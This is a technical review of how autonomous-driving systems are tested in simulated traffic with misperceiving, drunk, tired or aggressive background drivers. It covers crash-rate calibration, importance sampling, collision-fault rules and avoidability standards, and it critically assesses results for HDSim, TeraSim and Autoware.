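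Even with the wider interval, a loss of 54.5 points is far too large to be due to chance. The 2.2-point difference between aggressive and drunk traffic does not show which is more dangerous. The 21-point gap between drunk drivers and drunk, distracted drivers is the strangest result in the table, but it is near the limit of what chance could produce and may need no other explanation.

Other teams do publish such information. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, trained each model three times and found that the Driving Score on Longest6 v2's 36 routes varied by 1 to 7 points, depending on the model's sensors and network. This variation includes differences between trained models, which repeated tests of one model would not show. The results still suggest that an average over ten routes can shift by several points for reasons unrelated to the surrounding traffic.

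### Newer driving systems

The six tested systems date from 2022 to 2024, and driving systems have since improved considerably on the main benchmark, *Bench2Drive*. In June 2026, AlignDrive led the public leaderboard with 89.07 points, while TF++ had 84.21 and VAD had 42.35. The leaderboard did not include TransFuser v6, Nguyen and colleagues' successor to TF++, which scores 95.2.

*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) reports an even higher score of 97.71. Its framework adds separate driving skills, such as merging and passing obstacles, to an existing model called AutoMoT. The combination slightly outscores the 97.02 of PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert that reads the true positions of all objects from the simulator. However, the team revised the skills using records of drives on the benchmark's own routes.

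Scores on Bench2Drive leave little room for improvement, but the benchmark is easier than they suggest. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) points out that each route contains only one dangerous scenario and that the models have already trained in the test towns. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that Bench2Drive also leaves the penalty for slow driving out of its Driving Score.

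Longer routes are still difficult for driving systems. On Longest6 v2, TransFuser v6 scores 62 and HiP-AD scores only 7, although HiP-AD scores 86.8 on Bench2Drive. Huang and colleagues did not use Longest6 in their revisions, and their framework raised AutoMoT's score on it from 25 to 52. In Town13, where routes average 12.39 kilometres and contain about 100 scenarios each, TransFuser v6 scores 3.52 without training in that town.

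No published test seems to have put any of these newer systems among HDSim's drivers. Srewa and colleagues cite HDSim and have agents with three driving styles, but each of their tests includes only one of these agents, as the system under test. They leave traffic with several interacting agents to future work.

TransFuser v6 might handle misperceiving drivers better than TF++ did. Its training data came from an expert that Nguyen and colleagues had modified to depend less on exact knowledge of other vehicles. This expert also brakes for nearby visible hazards that are not yet on a collision course, and it leaves extra room for oncoming cars when it turns across their path. This behavior should help when another driver does something unexpected. But TransFuser v6's high score on Bench2Drive is weak evidence that it would handle such drivers well, since InterFuser scored perfectly in normal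 traffic and still lost more than half its score among aggressive drivers.

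## Whether the misperceiving drivers resemble real ones

Simulated traffic can be unrealistic in two ways. Individual drivers may behave in ways no person would, or they may behave plausibly but make mistakes far more often than people do. For example, thirty drunk drivers on the same few streets are unrealistic even if each one drives exactly like a real drunk driver. Conversely, a simulator can produce the right number of crashes per mile with drivers whose mistakes are nothing like human ones.

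Li and colleagues checked how individual HDSim drivers behave, but not how common their errors are on real roads. A group at the University of Michigan instead adjusted how often its simulated drivers overlook things until the resulting crashes matched official statistics.

### Recognising a style from a trajectory

Li and colleagues checked the resemblance using INTERACTION, a dataset of real traffic trajectories without driving-style labels. Five people with two or three years of driving experience labelled 3,901 of these trajectories as aggressive, cautious, fatigued or distracted. The team trained three standard classifiers on the labelled trajectories: a random forest, a support vector machine and a k-nearest-neighbours classifier. They then used the classifiers to identify the style of simulated trajectories, 900 for each style.

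The result for each style is an F1 score, averaged over the three classifiers:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For the aggressive style, P is the share of trajectories labelled aggressive that came from aggressive drivers, and R is the share of aggressive drivers' trajectories that were labelled aggressive. A classifier that guessed at random among four equally common styles would score about 25%. The team compared HDSim with CARLA's driver settings, which offer only an aggressive and a cautious style, and with the learned simulator ProSim.

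| Style | CARLA settings (F1, %) | ProSim (F1, %) | HDSim (F1, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 82.6 | 86.5 | 97.8 |
| Cautious | 66.7 | 88.3 | 98.1 |
| Fatigued | – | 53.5 | 72.7 |
| Distracted | – | 0.0 | 45.0 |

The classifiers recognised HDSim's aggressive and cautious drivers almost perfectly but its distracted drivers poorly. A classifier would score 45.0 if, for example, it found 45% of the distracted drivers and was right 45% of the time when it labelled a driver distracted.

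Li and colleagues report that HDSim's average lead is 23.3% over CARLA and 21.3% over ProSim, both measured in percentage points. More than half of the lead over ProSim comes from the distracted style, on which ProSim scored zero. Over the other three styles, the lead averages 13.4 points. ProSim was also at a disadvantage because it is designed to take concrete instructions about behaviour, and the team gave it HDSim's general style descriptions.

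The check left out drunk drivers, although they lowered the driving system InterFuser's score by 52.3 points. It also left out every combination of influences. The mixed traffic in the main tests, which was the most lifelike, consisted of three such combinations. Each included either drunkenness, which the team had not checked, or distraction, which they had found hard to recognise from driving style.

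The annotators also had no label for a normal driver. If they had to assign every trajectory to one of the four styles, they must have labeled much ordinary driving as cautious or fatigued.

### Why a recognisable style is weak evidence

The five annotators could not see from a trajectory whether a driver was tired, so they had to label it by their own idea of how tired people drive. Li and colleagues do not report how often the annotators agreed. The LLM behind HDSim was trained on text by people who probably hold similar ideas, and it works from example scripts that Li and colleagues wrote by hand. A high F1 score may therefore mainly reflect an idea of aggressive driving common to the annotators, the team and the LLM's training text. That idea could be accurate, but the classifiers' results cannot confirm it.

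Exaggerated driving is also easier to classify, because it lies further from the boundary a classifier draws between styles. A simulated driver who went twice as fast as any real aggressive driver would still count as a success. A distracted driver on an empty road, however, looks like any other driver, because the distraction shows only when there is something to react to. HDSim's high score for aggression is therefore little evidence that its aggressive drivers are realistic, and its low score for distraction is not clear evidence that its distracted drivers are unrealistic.

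The team's other comparison is better suited to detecting exaggeration. For each style, the team measured the Wasserstein distance between real and simulated drivers, which is the average amount one group's values would have to shift to match the other's. If every simulated driver were exactly 1 m/s slower than a real counterpart, the distance for speed would be 1. The result Li and colleagues quote, 0.007 for the mean acceleration of fatigued drivers, is the smallest of their twelve distances. Mean acceleration is close to zero for almost any drive if speeding up and braking cancel out.

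For mean speed, the distances range from 0.92 to 3.16 across the four styles. Assuming the unit is metres per second, 3.16 is a serious mismatch, because training did not reward the network that drives HDSim's cars for exceeding 6 m/s. HDSim still came closer to the real drivers than ProSim did, with distances 38% lower for speed, 27% for acceleration and 14% for heading. Some of the mismatch may come from the roads, because the team compared drives through a CARLA town with recordings made elsewhere.

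Even if the simulated cars moved exactly like real ones, that would not confirm that real drivers misperceive in the same way, since a driver who overestimates gaps can follow the same path as one who accepts shorter gaps. Testing the cause would require measuring perception. Researchers could ask tired and rested people in a driving simulator to estimate gaps, then compare their errors with the factors in HDSim's code. They could also record where drivers look before they fail to react. Apart from three crashes that the team matched with official records, the evidence that HDSim is realistic concerns only how its cars move.

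### Recording people who drive aggressively on request

Srewa and colleagues object that HDSim and similar simulators represent driving styles through "engineered or learned proxies". Their alternative, PersonaDrive, begins with recordings of people who know which style they are supposed to adopt. Fifteen licensed, non-professional drivers drove through CARLA with a steering wheel, pedals and three large screens. Together they covered 55 routes with 21 types of traffic situation. Each participant drove each of their routes three times, in random order, under a different instruction each time:

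- Conservative: keep to 10–15 mph on surface streets and 25–35 mph on the highway, and yield whenever possible.
- Neutral: follow traffic laws, and drive safely at a reasonable speed.
- Aggressive: drive as fast as possible without crashing, tailgate, and cut off merging vehicles.

Average speed rose from 9.8 mph under the conservative instruction to 13.2 under the neutral one and 17.5 under the aggressive one. The same person drove the same route each time, so differences between drivers or roads can't explain the increase. The driving style was also known from the instruction, whereas the annotators of the INTERACTION trajectories had to guess it afterwards.

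The aggressive driving in the recordings was still acted. The team told participants to drive at conservative speeds or to tailgate aggressively, so the recorded differences partly reflect those instructions. A participant who tailgates on request in a simulator is also in no danger, and may do it differently from someone who is late for work.

PersonaDrive's recordings provide almost no evidence about fatigue or distraction, because people cannot overlook a car on request. The equipment made oversights even less likely by showing the surrounding vehicles in a bird's-eye view and displaying a red flag when a hazard came into sight. The recordings are relevant to HDSim's account of aggression, however, because people can tailgate on request. If the participants followed the instruction to tailgate, they did so with an unaltered view of the road, which suggests that aggressive driving does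 not require a misjudged distance.

At every step, a PersonaDrive agent retrieves the two moments most like the current scene from recordings of the requested style. A vision-language-action model, which turns images and text into driving commands, then plans the agent's path by analogy with those moments. To change the style, a tester only changes which recordings the agent searches. As in HDSim, one trained model handles all styles, but PersonaDrive adds examples to the model's input instead of falsifying the scene.

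The agents reproduce only part of the difference between the human participants' aggressive and conservative driving. The agents' average speed was 19.8% higher in the aggressive style than in the conservative one, while the participants' was 79% higher. The comparison is rough because the agents drove different routes.

Srewa and colleagues have so far tested such agents only one at a time, and computing time is one obstacle to filling a street with them. One agent takes about 0.56 seconds per step, so thirty agents computed one after another would take almost 17 seconds. HDSim takes 0.023 seconds for thirty drivers, though on different hardware.

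### Drivers who overlook things at a calibrated rate

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes the Michigan group's approach. Its traffic runs in TeraSim, an open-source simulator built on SUMO and described in *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025).

The cars in TeraSim normally follow the Intelligent Driver Model, with parameters from two datasets of real driving, and change lanes according to SUMO's standard rules. These rules are meant for crash-free traffic, so Liu and colleagues added a *human error model* to produce crashes. At each time step, every vehicle has some probability of neglecting another vehicle, a traffic light or a sign for a certain time.

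One simple way to alter a simulated driver's perception is to make the driver overlook an object. A driver who overlooks a red light may run it, and a driver who overlooks a car may fail to yield to it at a roundabout or turn left across its path.

Liu and colleagues chose neglect because of a 2015 report by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, on the critical reasons for crashes. They say such studies identify recognition errors due to inattention as the major factor in real collisions. That supports simulating neglect but doesn't establish how often it should happen, because crash investigations leave out inattention that didn't lead to a crash. The same number of crashes could result from frequent inattention that rarely causes a crash or from rare inattention that causes one more often.

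The team therefore adjusted the probabilities of neglect to fit Michigan crash data from 2016 to 2021. The simulated traffic then had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the state's records. The types of crash and the kinds of road where they happened also closely matched those in Ann Arbor.

This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the probabilities were free to move until the numbers agreed. Two invented versions of the simulator show how much the fit leaves open:

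| | Lapses per million miles | Share that end in a crash | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few long lapses | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 |
| Many short lapses | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 3 |

Both versions match the recorded crash rate exactly, but in the second, a tested system meets a hundred times as many inattentive drivers and has to cope with each for less time. A system that recovers slowly from small disturbances might do much worse in the second version, and one that cannot make an emergency stop might do worse in the first. Matching the types and locations of crashes as well rules out some versions but probably leaves many others.

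Independent validation would use data that was not used in the fitting. The team could keep the probabilities fixed and simulate a different city, or check whether near-misses occur as often as on real roads. Liu and colleagues report the simulated traffic's density, speeds and waiting times at lights, but had no real data to compare them with.

The target crash rate is also uncertain. Sun and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, give the average human driver 1.86 crashes per million miles. The later figure of 3.00 is 61% higher, and neither paper explains the difference. The simulated roads replicate Mcity, the university's test track, which has six signalised junctions and three roundabouts. Real roads like these may not have the same crash rate as Michigan as a whole.

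A simulator can have the right average rate of lapses but distribute them unrealistically. On real roads, lapses presumably cluster, since a drunk or exhausted driver may make several mistakes within a minute. The published description of TeraSim does not link a driver's lapses to one another. If TeraSim draws each lapse independently, it will almost never produce such a driver. HDSim can, because its drivers stay drunk or tired throughout a route, but it has no data on how many of them a street should contain.

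### Counting crashes in accelerated traffic

At three crashes per million miles, a simulator would spend nearly all its time on uneventful driving. Liu and colleagues therefore make dangerous behaviour more frequent and correct for this afterwards, a method called *importance sampling*. Let p(u | s) be the natural probability that the background drivers take the actions u in situation s, and q(u | s) the probability in the accelerated test. Each simulated drive i gets a weight Wᵢ, which is the product of p(u | s) / q(u | s) over all its time steps. If cᵢ is 1 for a drive that ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, the estimate from n drives is

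crash probability ≈ (1/n) Σ cᵢWᵢ

Suppose a driver approaching a junction overlooks the tested car once in 100,000 approaches, and the tested system crashes in half of these cases and never otherwise. The true crash probability is then 5 in a million. The accelerated test multiplies the probability of a lapse by 3,000, the factor that Liu and colleagues use, which raises it to 3%:

1. In 10,000 approaches, about 300 drivers overlook the tested car.
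2. About 150 of these lapses end in a crash.
3. Each crash has a weight of 0.00001 / 0.03, or 1/3,000.
4. The estimate is (150 / 3,000) / 10,000, which is again 5 in a million.

Ordinary simulation would need about 30 million approaches to produce 150 crashes. Approaches without a lapse have a weight slightly above one, but they add nothing to the sum because they end safely.

Liu and colleagues call the result unbiased, which is correct only in the sense that the accelerated test gives, on average, the same crash rate as the unaccelerated simulator would. But every weight depends on p, the assumed natural probability of a lapse. If real drivers overlook cars ten times as often as that, the estimate in this example is ten times too low, however many drives the team simulates.

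The accelerated testing affects only one background vehicle at a time. At each step, for every background vehicle, the program multiplies the natural probability of each possible next action by the estimated chance that the action leads to a crash with the tested car, then adds up the products. The vehicle with the highest total becomes the challenger, and all others keep their natural behaviour.

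The testers treat the driving system as a black box, so they estimate the chance of a crash by putting a model of a human driver in its place. A poor estimate slows the test by making the wrong events more frequent, but it does not by itself distort the measured crash rate as long as every dangerous action remains possible.

Multiplying by 3,000 could make some lapses constant or even push a probability above one. Liu and colleagues therefore limit the increased probability to 0.1 for collisions at junctions and 0.01 for those elsewhere. A lapse at a roundabout with a natural probability of 1 in 100,000 would thus rise to 1%, not 3%, and a crash after it would have a weight of 1/1,000. The limits also keep junctions, where most crashes happen, from crowding out the other places. (The paper also prints a formula that multiplies probabilities already adding up to one by 3,000. This cannot be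 what the program does.)

### Lapses or deliberate attacks

Liu and colleagues write that background vehicles in the accelerated test learn "strategic adversarial maneuvers", which sounds like KING, the method that steers other cars into the tested one. Elsewhere, however, they write that the program multiplies the natural probability of each predicted collision type, which changes how often those collisions occur.

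The weights help determine how much of the test still works through neglect. If no natural driver would ever perform a manoeuvre, p is zero for it, and any crash it causes has zero weight. Such crashes add nothing to the estimated rate, however often they occur in the simulation. In the traffic that Liu and colleagues describe, the ordinary driving rules avoid crashes and neglect makes them possible, so the crashes that contribute to the estimate must come mainly from neglect.

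The adversarial part is the selection of driver and moment. The program makes a lapse more likely when and in whom it would most endanger the tested car, but the driver still hits the car because he or she has overlooked it.

TeraSim allows exceptions. Sun and colleagues define a dangerous event by a trigger, a behaviour and a probability. For example, a rear-end event can begin when a driver comes within 20 metres of a vehicle ahead that is at least 5 m/s slower. The behaviour can be a general command or a precisely controlled trajectory, which is an action-level perturbation. If the tester gives such a trajectory a natural probability above zero, the resulting crashes count too.

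Sun and colleagues also use reinforcement learning to adjust how often events occur, while the later study describes a fixed factor. Neither paper reports how many crashes came from neglect and how many from prescribed trajectories, so the share from neglect is unknown, though it is probably large.

### Autoware among inattentive drivers

Liu and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system intended to drive without human supervision under specified conditions. In the accelerated traffic, the system drove laps around the simulated Mcity. Each lap ended when the car crashed or completed the route, and about 3,500 laps took 936 hours of computing. The estimated rate was one crash every 332 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan.

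Autoware received the true positions of all objects, so its own perception caused none of these crashes. With real sensors it might have done worse. The team also excluded laps in which the simulation or Autoware behaved abnormally, for example when the car got stuck, so the results leave out the hazard of a car stopped in a roundabout.

Another weakness of the comparison with people is that the simulator counts every contact, including those at less than 5 mph, while official records presumably omit many minor bumps.

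Sun and colleagues had earlier reported 4.16 crashes per thousand miles for the same system, from about 6,000 laps and also 936 hours. Their figure for human drivers was lower, so by their numbers Autoware crashed more than 2,000 times as often. Perhaps the later analysis dropped many of the same laps as abnormal, but this isn't stated in either paper. The factor of 1,000 is therefore best read as an order of magnitude, though Autoware did far worse than the simulated human drivers in both analyses.

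Simulated human drivers share the roads with the same inattentive people and have lapses of their own, yet they crash only about three times per million miles. Autoware's much higher rate has two possible explanations. Other drivers' lapses may be common, and simulated humans may avoid a crash in nearly all of them while Autoware does not. Or Autoware may often crash when nobody has overlooked anything. The paper does not separate these cases, but a tester could do so by running the same laps with neglect switched off.

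The three faults that Liu and colleagues describe in detail depend on inattentive traffic to very different degrees:

- *A replanning freeze.* A car entering a small roundabout encroached slightly on Autoware's path. Autoware planned a new path to keep its distance, which triggered an unknown error, and it stayed where it was. The error appeared only when the two cars were in a particular relative position. The team reported it to Autoware's developers, who fixed it.
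- *A failure to yield.* When Autoware had right of way, it did not slow down for a car that was clearly not going to stop. It responded only once the other car had entered its path, which led to several crashes.
- *A prediction that ignored a red light.* Autoware was turning left on green when it stopped in the junction and blocked the traffic. It expected a car from the side to continue at its current speed, although that car faced a red light. Autoware's manual already listed this limitation.

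The failure to yield is the problem most clearly caused by the other drivers' misperception, since attentive drivers would normally have waited. Liu and colleagues call the other cars aggressive, but a driver who has not seen Autoware would enter the roundabout in the same way. The replanning freeze needed only a slight encroachment, which careful drivers may also cause. Laps with this freeze ended with a stuck car, so under the team's rule they did not count towards the crash rate.

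Autoware blocked the junction because it did not account for the other car's red light. This failure required no misperception, since the other car only had to be approaching the junction. If Autoware assumed that every car facing a red light would stop, it would no longer block the junction, but it would be less prepared for a driver who had overlooked the light.

The team repeated the test with a real car on the Mcity track, surrounded by virtual traffic. As the real car crossed on green, a virtual car ran a red light from the side. The real car braked but still collided with it. The car would predict better if it used the light as evidence of what the other driver will probably do, and then checked whether that driver was slowing down.

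Sun and colleagues describe a crash that required two dangerous events in succession. A background car cut in aggressively, and Autoware braked to a complete stop. When the road cleared, Autoware accelerated so hesitantly that the driver behind failed to react in time and hit it. If the accelerated test had made each event 3,000 times as likely, this crash would have a weight of about one in nine million. The crash would barely change the estimated crash rate, but it gives Autoware's developers a specific weakness to correct.

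## When a collision counts against the tested system

The driver who ran into the hesitating Autoware car would probably get the blame in a police report, although Autoware's slow start contributed to the crash. Misperceiving drivers cause many collisions in which blame and cause come apart like this. They can also cause collisions that nobody in the tested car's position could have prevented. A tester has to ask several separate questions about each one:

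- *Involvement*: did the tested car touch another road user?
- *Legal fault*: did the tested car cause the collision by breaking a traffic rule?
- *Avoidability*: could a stated reference driver have prevented the collision from the same starting situation?
- *Defensive driving*: could the tested car have stayed out of that situation, for instance by slowing down earlier?

If a drunk driver hits the tested car while it waits at a red light, the tested car is merely involved in the collision. If the drunk driver instead runs a red light 60 metres ahead and the tested car does not brake because its own light is green, the tested car is still not legally at fault, but it has failed to prevent an avoidable collision.

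### How scoring rules treat a car that is hit

HDSim used the rules in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*. Like the later versions, they make no exception for a car that another driver hits, even from behind or at a standstill. The scoring program might still ignore some contacts, but Li and colleagues mention no such filter. Each collision with another car multiplies the score by 0.6, so a car that other drivers hit twice while it waits at junctions drops from 100 points to 36, the same as if it had driven into two cars itself.

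Some of this strictness is deliberate. CARLA's scenarios require the tested car to avoid a driver who runs a red light and to brake for vehicles that cut in. But a scenario's designer can leave the tested car enough room to react. HDSim's dangerous situations arise during the drive, so nobody has checked beforehand whether the car can avoid a collision.

Other benchmarks try to leave out collisions that the tested car did not cause. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) follows the rules of the nuPlan benchmark, which depend on the positions and movements of the two vehicles:

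| Situation at the moment of contact | Does it count against the tested car? |
|---|---|
| The tested car is slower than 0.1 m/s | No |
| The other road user is stationary | Yes |
| The tested car drives into a moving road user ahead | Yes |
| Another road user hits the tested car from behind or from the side | Only if the tested car is changing lanes |

*ReactBench-AD* (2026) uses similar rules but is stricter in places. Any sideways contact with a pedestrian or cyclist counts against the system if the tested car is moving, and the exemption for being hit from behind doesn't apply if the car is reversing.

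These rules are easy to compute, but they only approximate legal fault and do not measure avoidability. If another car cuts in two metres ahead and the tested car's front bumper hits it, the collision counts, even though perhaps nobody could have braked in time. If the tested car brakes hard for no reason and the car behind hits it, the collision does not count. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), which uses language models to write collision scenarios for CARLA, estimates fault from the tested car's speed and the other vehicle's position, and separately labels each collision as avoidable or unavoidable.

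Counting only the collisions in which the tested car hits another road user would not be enough. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) records whether the tested car hit an approaching vehicle or the approaching vehicle hit it, but treats both as accidents that need explaining. In one test, CARLA's built-in autopilot had to change lanes around an obstacle. At low speed, it had accidents when the approaching vehicle was about 20 metres away, well below the critical distance of 31.5 metres. At higher speeds it never changed lanes, which the paper calls over-cautious. A system can avoid nearly all at-fault collisions by staying still, so a count of them needs to be paired with a measure of progress.

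### HDSim's three crashes

Li and colleagues describe three crashes, one for each layer of their driver model. They give no speeds or distances in the text and do not analyse fault.

In the first, an aggressive driver suddenly cuts in without yielding, and the tested car continues straight and collides with it. Legally, the aggressive driver is probably to blame. Whether the tested car did anything wrong depends on the gap between the cars when the other driver cut in. Suppose the other car is 4 m/s slower and the tested system needs half a second to react, during which the gap shrinks by 2 metres. If the car cut in 8 metres ahead, 6 metres remain, and braking at 1.3 m/s² is enough. If it cut in 3 metres ahead, only 1 metre remains, and the tested car would have to brake at 8 m/s², which is close to the limit on a dry road.

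The misperception may not have caused this cut-in. Roach's map reaches only 8 metres behind the car it drives, so even with an accurate map, it could move in front of a tested car that was further back than that.

In the second crash, a fatigued driver reacts late and hits the tested car, which has braked abruptly. Most fault rules would excuse the tested car, but it matters why the car braked. If a child had run into the road, it was right to brake. If it braked for a shadow or for a car in another lane, it has a defect, which led to a crash only because the driver behind was tired.

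How hard the tested car braked also matters. Suppose it and the car behind are both travelling at 13.4 m/s (30 mph), 15 metres apart, and the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the tested car also brakes at 6 m/s², the driver behind would need a gap of about 20 metres to avoid hitting it, so they collide. If the tested car brakes at 3 m/s², the two never come closer than about 8 metres. So if the tested car had room to brake gently, a safer system would have done so. Under what Liu and colleagues call behavioural safety, an assessment must consider whether a system's hard braking could cause a rear-end collision.

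In the third crash, a distracted driver misses early cues and the tested car "fails to brake in time". This sounds most like a fault in the tested system, but the car could have braked too late either because the system was slow to respond or because the other driver left it almost no time.

### What a matching crash report can show

Li and colleagues match these crashes to three case reports in NHTSA's National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey. They conclude that the failures found with HDSim are likely to happen in real traffic and are not artefacts of the simulation.

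One matching report per crash is weak evidence for this. It shows that a similar sequence of events has happened at least once, which few people would doubt when the crash involves a driver cutting in or a tired driver braking late. A team searching a large archive can probably find a match for most plausible crashes. The match does not show how often such crashes happen, or that the real driver misperceived the road in the way HDSim's code prescribes.

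It is also weak evidence about the tested system. The case numbers begin with 2005 and 2007, so the vehicle that corresponds to the tested car almost certainly had a human driver, who also crashed. The closer the match, the more reason to ask whether the collision was avoidable.

Crashes of automated cars are a closer comparison, and they suggest that HDSim's second case is the most typical. Between October 2014 and March 2020, other vehicles rear-ended cars in automated mode at 4.8 times the rate for conventional cars in a naturalistic driving study. That figure alone does not show how much the automated cars' own braking contributed. Liu and colleagues also cite a finding that over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes involved neither unusual road conditions nor dangerous behaviour beforehand. If this is right, streets full of drunk and aggressive drivers represent only a small part of the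 traffic in which automated cars crash.

### One collision, two standards

Suppose a driver who has not seen the tested car pulls out of a side road and stops across its lane. The tested car is travelling at 13.4 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s². Ignoring steering, its stopping distance is

d = vt + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the braking rate. The second term is about 15 metres. An automated system that reacts in 0.5 seconds travels another 6.7 metres before it brakes, so it stops in about 21.7 metres. A human driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds travels another 20.1 metres and stops in about 35.1 metres.

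| Distance at which the car pulls out | System reacting in 0.5 s | Driver reacting in 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | Stops | Stops |
| 30 m | Stops with 8.3 m to spare | Hits at 7.8 m/s |
| 15 m | Hits at 8.9 m/s | Hits at 13.4 m/s |

At 30 metres, a system that reacts in half a second can avoid the collision, but one that reacts only as fast as a human cannot. A regulator who requires only human performance might accept the crash, while a developer whose system should react in half a second would want to know why it did not.

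At 15 metres, neither can stop once the other car pulls out. But the tested system could have stopped in time if it had slowed to 10.7 m/s (24 mph) as it approached the side road, so the collision was still avoidable a few seconds earlier. A driver who slows down at every side road will avoid more such collisions but will also annoy everyone behind, so how much of this caution to demand is a matter of judgement.

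### Reference drivers

A tester who calls a collision avoidable has to state who could have avoided it. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, the system should be able to avoid the collisions that a competent and careful human driver could avoid.

Waymo uses a more specific model. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues describe tests in which another road user creates a conflict that requires an urgent evasive manoeuvre. They compare Waymo's system with a model, fitted to data on how people respond, of an unimpaired driver who is looking at the hazard. This is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. HDSim puts such drivers in the surrounding traffic, so Waymo's attentive driver would be a natural choice to put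 in the tested car's place.

The standard for counting a collision against the tested system must not depend on that system's weaknesses. *Generating Critical Scenarios for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2024) excludes collisions that are beyond the tested system's ability to handle. This sensibly removes unavoidable collisions, but if a tester measures that ability by the system's actual performance, crashes caused by weak braking will also be excluded.

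With HDSim, a tester could apply a reference driver in the following way:

1. Rewind the simulation to the moment when the other driver's dangerous movement first became visible.
2. Let the reference driver control the tested car from the same position and speed.
3. Keep the other driver's misperception exactly as it was, but let that driver respond to the new situation.
4. If the reference driver avoids the collision, count it against the tested system.
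5. Otherwise, rewind a few seconds further and try again, to find out whether earlier caution would have helped.

The third step matters because only some misperceiving drivers would react to the tested car's braking. Li and colleagues did not take this step for any of their collisions. Doing so could show, for example, whether three competent systems scored almost the same in HDSim's mixed traffic because they all faced the same unavoidable crashes.

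### A test graded by required braking

The Michigan group that developed the calibrated traffic also has a test, the Driver Licensing Test, that addresses in advance whether collisions are avoidable. In it, Liu and colleagues put a driving system through 14 types of situation, which together represent 71.5% of the crashes in the urban conditions they consider. The surrounding road users follow planned movements and do not misperceive anything.

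The team explains the grading using the example of a car that cuts in. Each case has a starting distance and a speed difference, from which they calculate the minimum braking the tested car needs to avoid a collision. They then compare this with how hard people braked in cut-ins, based on recordings that contain 11,701 of them:

| Risk level | Braking required, compared with people in the recordings | Used in the test? |
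|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Among the gentlest 20% | No |
| Low | Between the gentlest 20% and the hardest 10% | Yes |
| Mid | Among the hardest 10%, but not the hardest 1% | Yes |
| High | Among the hardest 1% | Yes |
| Infeasible | Harder than people were observed to brake | No |

The system drives each case three times and fails the case if a collision occurs in any run. If it fails one case, it fails that type of situation.

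Autoware passed 6 of the 14 types. (The paper's introduction says eight, but its abstract, results and table all say six.) It had no collisions when it followed another car, turned left across traffic or merged into a roundabout. In seven of the eight types it failed, another road user moved into its path:

| Situation | Cases passed | Cases failed |
|---|---|---|
| A car cuts in | 32 | 14 |
| A car drifts out of its lane, same direction | 39 | 7 |
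| An oncoming car drifts into Autoware's lane | 0 | 51 |
| A car turns left across Autoware's path | 36 | 21 |
| A car turns right into Autoware's path | 33 | 39 |
| A pedestrian or cyclist crosses away from a crossing | 7 | 26 |
| A car enters the roundabout in front of Autoware | 19 | 55 |

The remaining failure occurred when Autoware itself turned right, with 11 collisions in 37 cases. The other road user would be legally to blame for many of the collisions in the table. The pattern matches the failure to yield that the team found in its inattentive traffic.

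Because the team knows how much braking each case requires, it can identify what went wrong. In one collision with a left-turning car, Autoware needed to brake at more than 4.3 m/s². It started braking within a second but never exceeded 3 m/s². In another collision, classed as low risk, a pedestrian stepped out 14.7 metres ahead, and Autoware braked late and at no more than 2.5 m/s². HDSim's crash reports lack this kind of detail.

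The team also tested a Tesla with Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 on a track, with a left-turning dummy car and a dummy pedestrian away from a crossing. The Tesla passed all ten cases at about 20 mph, so an automated car can handle at least some cases of each type. Autoware had failed both types in simulation, but not necessarily in the same cases.

The grading's upper limit on braking may be too low. It comes from recordings of ordinary traffic, which show how hard people had to brake, and they may be able to brake much harder. An attentive driver with good brakes might therefore avoid a collision in some cases that count as infeasible. Required braking is also a poor measure when an oncoming car keeps coming, since stopping does not get the tested car out of its way. Autoware failed all 51 cases, which may reveal a serious weakness, but the result would be more convincing if a reference driver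 had passed some of the cases.

### More collisions, fewer ways out

A testing method judged by how many collisions it produces may score better simply by causing crashes the tested car cannot avoid. *Generating Socially Acceptable Perturbations for Efficient Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) addressed this when training an attacking car. The attacker was rewarded for luring the tested car into a crash that was the tested car's responsibility, and penalized when the attacker itself was responsible.

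*SaFeR* replaces responsibility with avoidability. For a situation s, it defines

V(s) = min over policies π of [max over times t of h(sₜ)]

Here h is −1 while the two vehicles are more than a small safety distance apart, and a large positive number when they are closer. The maximum is taken over the moments of a drive and the minimum over driving policies, so V(s) is the worst value of h under the best policy. If V(s) is zero or less, at least one policy gets the tested car through safely. When choosing the attacking car's next movement, SaFeR strongly avoids any that would make V positive.

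To compare methods, the team first let the tested car follow its recorded path without reacting, and measured how often it collided. They then let a learned planner, DiffusionPlanner, drive the car and measured how often it got through safely, which they call the solution rate. These are the results on 1,000 recorded scenes from Waymo's dataset:

| Method | Collision rate without reacting | Solution rate |
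|---|---|---|
| ADV-BMT | 91.5% | 32.4% |
| ReGentS | 73.3% | 51.0% |
| SAFE-SIM | 61.6% | 54.9% |
| FREA | 53.6% | 71.9% |
| SaFeR | 76.1% | 86.5% |
| SaFeR without the limit on V | 82.7% | 52.7% |

The last two rows are the most informative because they differ only in whether SaFeR applies the limit. Without the limit, SaFeR produces slightly more collisions, but the planner escapes far less often.

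The team concludes that most of ADV-BMT's collisions are "theoretically unavoidable", but the experiment shows only that one planner, DiffusionPlanner, did not avoid them. A better planner might have. The comparison may also favour SaFeR, which learned its estimate of V partly from DiffusionPlanner's drives. Still, the method with the most collisions had the lowest solution rate on both datasets, so a high collision count is a poor reason to prefer one kind of background traffic over another.

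The same warning applies to HDSim, whose main evidence is how much it lowers the tested systems' scores. Its misperceiving drivers do not aim at the tested car, so its design is less likely than a search for collisions to produce situations where a crash is unavoidable. But it has no safeguard like the limit on V to prevent them.

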